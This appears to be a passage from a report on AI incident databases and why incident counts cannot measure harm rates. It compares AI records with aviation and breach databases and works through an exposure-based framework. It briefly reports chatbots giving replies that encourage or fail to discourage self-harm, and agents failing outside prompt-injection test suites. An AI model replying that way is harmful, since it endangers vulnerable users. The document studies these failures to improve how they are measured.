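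Kumar and colleagues were stricter with the Agent Incident Registry. They left the field for safeguard outcomes out of their statistics because most of their sources don't give that information. They add that people seldom report a safeguard that worked. Even if every published failure were fully coded, the codes would therefore give little evidence of how often safeguards succeed.

Turri and Dzombak had already complained about the shortage of causal detail in *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 conference poster. They compared the fields of the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and Where in the World is AI?, a map of AI systems. Most fields concerned matters such as sector and location. Under causes of harm, the comparison lists items such as the level of intent and the type of harm, neither of which names a fault. Using terms from biology, Turri and Dzombak called observable traits "phenotypical"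 and underlying factors "genotypical". They argued that databases relied too heavily on phenotypical traits, and that analysts might need a system's inputs and outputs, its training and test data, and a log of changes such as retraining.

They also thought lessons from AI failures would be hard to apply to other systems, because each failure tended to be specific to one system and its setting, whereas aircraft share physical parts. That was fair in 2022 but is less so now that thousands of products are built on a few companies' models and share any faults in them.

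Since Turri and Dzombak published the full paper in 2023, GMF's coders have labelled more incidents and the Agent Incident Registry has made some fields about mechanisms compulsory. But in a talk at a NIST workshop in May, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) still listed the difficulty of inferring causes from observable characteristics. She proposed linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems, which record a system's purpose, inputs and techniques. The registers could supply facts that a news story lacks, though one with only high-level entries wouldn't contain details like the Christmas offer in the furniture retailer's prompt.

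### Why counts are not rates

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the amount of use, such as conversations or miles driven, and the harm rate is the number of harms per unit of use. The count could rise because of a rise in exposure, the harm rate, or the share of harms recorded. In the invented refund example, exposure stayed the same, and a rise in the share recorded hid a fall in the harm rate.

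A change in exposure alone can greatly change the total number of reports. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, reports to ASRS fell 39 percent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, the year the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. By 2023 the total was back to 106,087. Readers cannot tell from these totals whether individual flights became safer.

NASA also tried to collect the missing denominator. In a separate survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, interviewers asked pilots about safety problems and how many hours and flights they had flown. According to the National Academies, the hours and flights were meant to serve as denominators for rates. But *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that a review advised against using the results to measure rates or trends.

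### Estimating exposure for AI incidents

Mengesha and colleagues proposed a way round these problems in April 2026. Their framework doesn't require an exact rate, only an estimate of whether harm is growing faster or slower than use. An analyst follows four steps:

1. Write a precise question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period.
2. Estimate the total harm in two consecutive periods. Recorded incidents give a minimum, and harm from a broader category can give a maximum.
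3. Estimate exposure in the same periods.
4. Compare the two trends and choose one of four categories.

For both estimates, the analyst should use an authoritative count if one exists. Otherwise, the analyst can derive a figure from related data or ask experts for a range. If the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, the analyst should abstain.

| | Harm per use is rising | Harm per use is falling |
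|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure is falling | Concentrating | Receding |

The April paper tests the method on two questions. The first is how many people in the United States who use chatbots for emotional support receive replies that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The second is how many injuries or cases of property damage self-driving cars cause per million miles on US roads.

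| | Chatbots and self-harm | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| AIID matches, 2024 and 2025 | 2 and 17 | 4 and 4 |
| Second source, 2024 and 2025 | 8 and 55 matches in the OECD monitor | 526 and 975 mandatory crash reports |
| Exposure, 2024 and 2025 | 64 million and 88 million users | 78 million and 156 million miles |
| Confidence in the harm trend | Low to medium | High |
| Category | Escalating | Mitigating |

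The result for cars is uncertain because it depends on estimates of mileage. On the April figures, crashes fell from 6.7 to 6.3 per million miles, a drop of only 7 percent. But the paper's plausible ranges for mileage include 86 million miles in 2024 and 145 million in 2025. With those figures, the crash rate rises from 6.1 to 6.7 per million miles, and the category changes to "escalating".

Mengesha and colleagues later revised the mileage. The April version treats an industry association's figure of 145 million miles as one year's driving, while the revised version treats it as a running total. Combined with other data on the growth of Waymo, the largest operator, that total gives 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. With these figures, the crash rate falls by about 42 percent, and the revised paper puts the probability of "mitigating" at 91 percent. The category is the same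 in both versions, but the size of the improvement depends almost entirely on how one reads the mileage figures.

The self-harm result has a weaker basis. No survey measured how many people used chatbots for emotional support, so the April paper estimates it from survey answers about using ChatGPT for entertainment and for learning. For harm, it cites OpenAI's October 2025 statement that about 0.15 percent of weekly users, or more than 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure describes what users wrote and doesn't measure how often ChatGPT replied badly.

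The share of cases that reached the news may also have changed. Matches in the OECD monitor rose almost sevenfold, while estimated use rose by about 40 percent. If a harmful conversation was five times as likely to become a news story in 2025 as in 2024, the harm rate didn't change. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the low count for 2024 probably reflects limited awareness and detection. "Escalating" may still be right, but the incident counts can't show whether the technology became more dangerous or was watched more closely.

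Deciding which records match a question takes judgement too. In a small test for the revised paper, the average kappa between human raters was 0.56 for the car question and 0.68 for the chatbot question. A language model's average kappa with the humans was higher, at 0.69 and 0.81. However, the researchers call this a sanity check and think one rater may have seen the model's labels.

The method's main stated limitation is its assumption that people report a stable share of harms, which viral stories and new reporting laws can change. It also misses spikes that reverse within a year, and analysts can't use its categories to rank different harms. A harm can be classed as "mitigating" even while the total harm grows, as happens with cars. Another stated concern is that officials might use "unclassifiable" as an excuse for doing nothing.

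The label "unclassifiable" may be common. It applied to three of the four questions in the revised paper's appendix: those about data breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled attacks, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and losses to deepfake investment scams. Fewer than ten such arrests are documented each year, while a handful of federal agencies alone ran about 60,000 facial recognition searches over several years. Nobody has an inventory of the searches by state and local police, who run most of them. A method that can return "unclassifiable" is more useful than one that always gives a number, because that result identifies the data a regulator should ask for.

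### Learning from reports without a rate

Aviation has used incident reports for half a century without needing them to measure how often incidents happen. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can confidentially report anything they think unsafe to ASRS. They have an incentive to report because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the fine or licence suspension if someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and people with a violation in the previous five years.

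Two analysts with aviation experience screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and may phone the sender to clarify what happened. Staff then remove all identifying details and destroy the original. According to the FAA, fewer than 20 percent of reports enter the database, so its coverage is narrowed a second time. NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify the accounts, and Kumar and colleagues note that NASA rules out using them to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

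The reports are still useful, because one credible account can justify a repair even when nobody knows how common the problem is. By the end of 2023 ASRS had sent 7,436 safety alerts to organisations that could act on them. One alert concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met official standards, but that it would enlarge a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather and move it closer to the runway edge.

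An equivalent for AI would need reports from engineers and operators, who know things that journalists don't. Turri and Dzombak recommended an anonymous channel for such reports, citing ASRS. But copying ASRS's practice of destroying the original report would have a drawback, because the cause of an AI failure may emerge only years later, when nobody could go back to the person who sent the report.

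Computer security has a precedent closer to the AIID because it also relies on public disclosures. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, launched the VERIS Community Database (VCDB) in 2013 with more than 1,200 data breaches. *The VERIS Community Database* (Dissent, 2013) quotes Verizon's announcement that the first batch came from the US health department and the websites of attorneys general. *Data Breach Databases* explains that coders describe each breach by who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and how. A hospital can use these records to see how other hospitals lost patient data and check its own systems for the same weaknesses.

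The hospital can't use them to learn which kind of breach is most common, because disclosure laws determine much of what becomes public. Verizon finds the same bias in its annual breach report, where attackers obtain personal data more often than any other kind, partly because regulations require companies to disclose breaches of customer data. The companies and agencies that contribute data to the report also change. Its count of breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in one year, while the count for the whole sector rose by about 40 percent. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and a different mix of contributors.

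### Which data answer which question

The table gives the least that a researcher needs for six common kinds of question.

| Question | What is enough | Study or use |
|---|---|---|
| Has something like our planned system failed before? | Event records | Kornilova and colleagues |
| Which harms are people reporting? | Event records | The AIID's incident roundups |
| What do our safety tests leave out? | Event records that say what triggered the failure | Kumar and colleagues |
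| What should we repair? | Cause codes based on inside evidence | ASRS alerts and the replies to them |
| How likely is harm? | Neither; it also takes data on exposure | Mengesha and colleagues |
| Did a repair work? | Neither; it takes a controlled comparison | The rebuilt agent incidents of Wang, Alam and colleagues |

**Finding precedents.** The AIID's case study from August 2026 describes how Trustible matches incidents to planned uses of AI. Kornilova and colleagues explain that searching by model or vendor name works badly because a popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, while the most relevant precedent may involve a different model. Trustible compares statements of intended use instead of the original documents because incident reports describe a failure and often omit the system's purpose, whereas company documents mix the purpose with details about data handling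 and controls. The method needs only what a company is willing to enter in its inventory of AI systems, so it can work even though companies often keep the rest confidential.

Such a search could find another shop's false refund promise before the furniture retailer launches its chatbot. The record needn't give the cause, because the retailer can test its chatbot for all three possible causes. Kornilova and colleagues don't report how often the matches are relevant. Trustible could measure this by asking customers to judge the first ten matches for a sample of projects, and by checking whether the search finds precedents that experts had already identified.

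The AI Incident Database has published regular roundups of new incidents since 2022. Readers can learn from them that a kind of harm has appeared or that scammers have adopted a new method, but the totals count only what was reported. Mylius similarly warns that the patterns and trends in the tracker that became MIT's are only illustrative until further study.

**Checking what tests omit.** A few well-documented cases are enough to show that a test suite has a gap. Kumar and colleagues only had to show that agents can fail without an attacker to establish that InjecAgent doesn't cover such failures. They caution against using the number of records to decide which tests to build first. Lambros and Wilson compare experts' security rankings with incident data, which requires more from the records because a ranking depends on how often people report each risk.

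An event record can be used to alert the right organisation, which then has to find the cause. After a report about taxi procedures at Charlotte airport, ASRS sent an alert to the authorities. The airport found that a ramp controller had given the crew incorrect instructions, so it worked with the controllers on their instructions. Someone who had coded the cause from the pilot's account alone might have recommended rewriting the procedures. Coding the cause of an AI incident from a news story could lead to the wrong fix in the same way.

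**Estimating risk.** The retailer can best estimate its chatbot's error rate from its own logs. If staff read 2,000 randomly chosen refund conversations and find three false promises, the estimated rate is 1.5 per thousand, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 4.4. No public database could provide as good an estimate, because none records the conversations that went well. Estimating the rate for a whole industry requires something like the April 2026 framework, along with usage figures that companies rarely publish.

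OpenAI strengthened ChatGPT's responses to people in distress in late 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues want data from 2026 before judging the effect. The number of news reports would be a poor measure, since it could fall because editors had lost interest or rise because of a new lawsuit. OpenAI could run the same set of conversations through the old and new versions of the model and have reviewers grade the replies without knowing which version produced them. It could then apply the same detection method to random samples of real conversations from before and after the release, to see whether any improvement holds outside the test.
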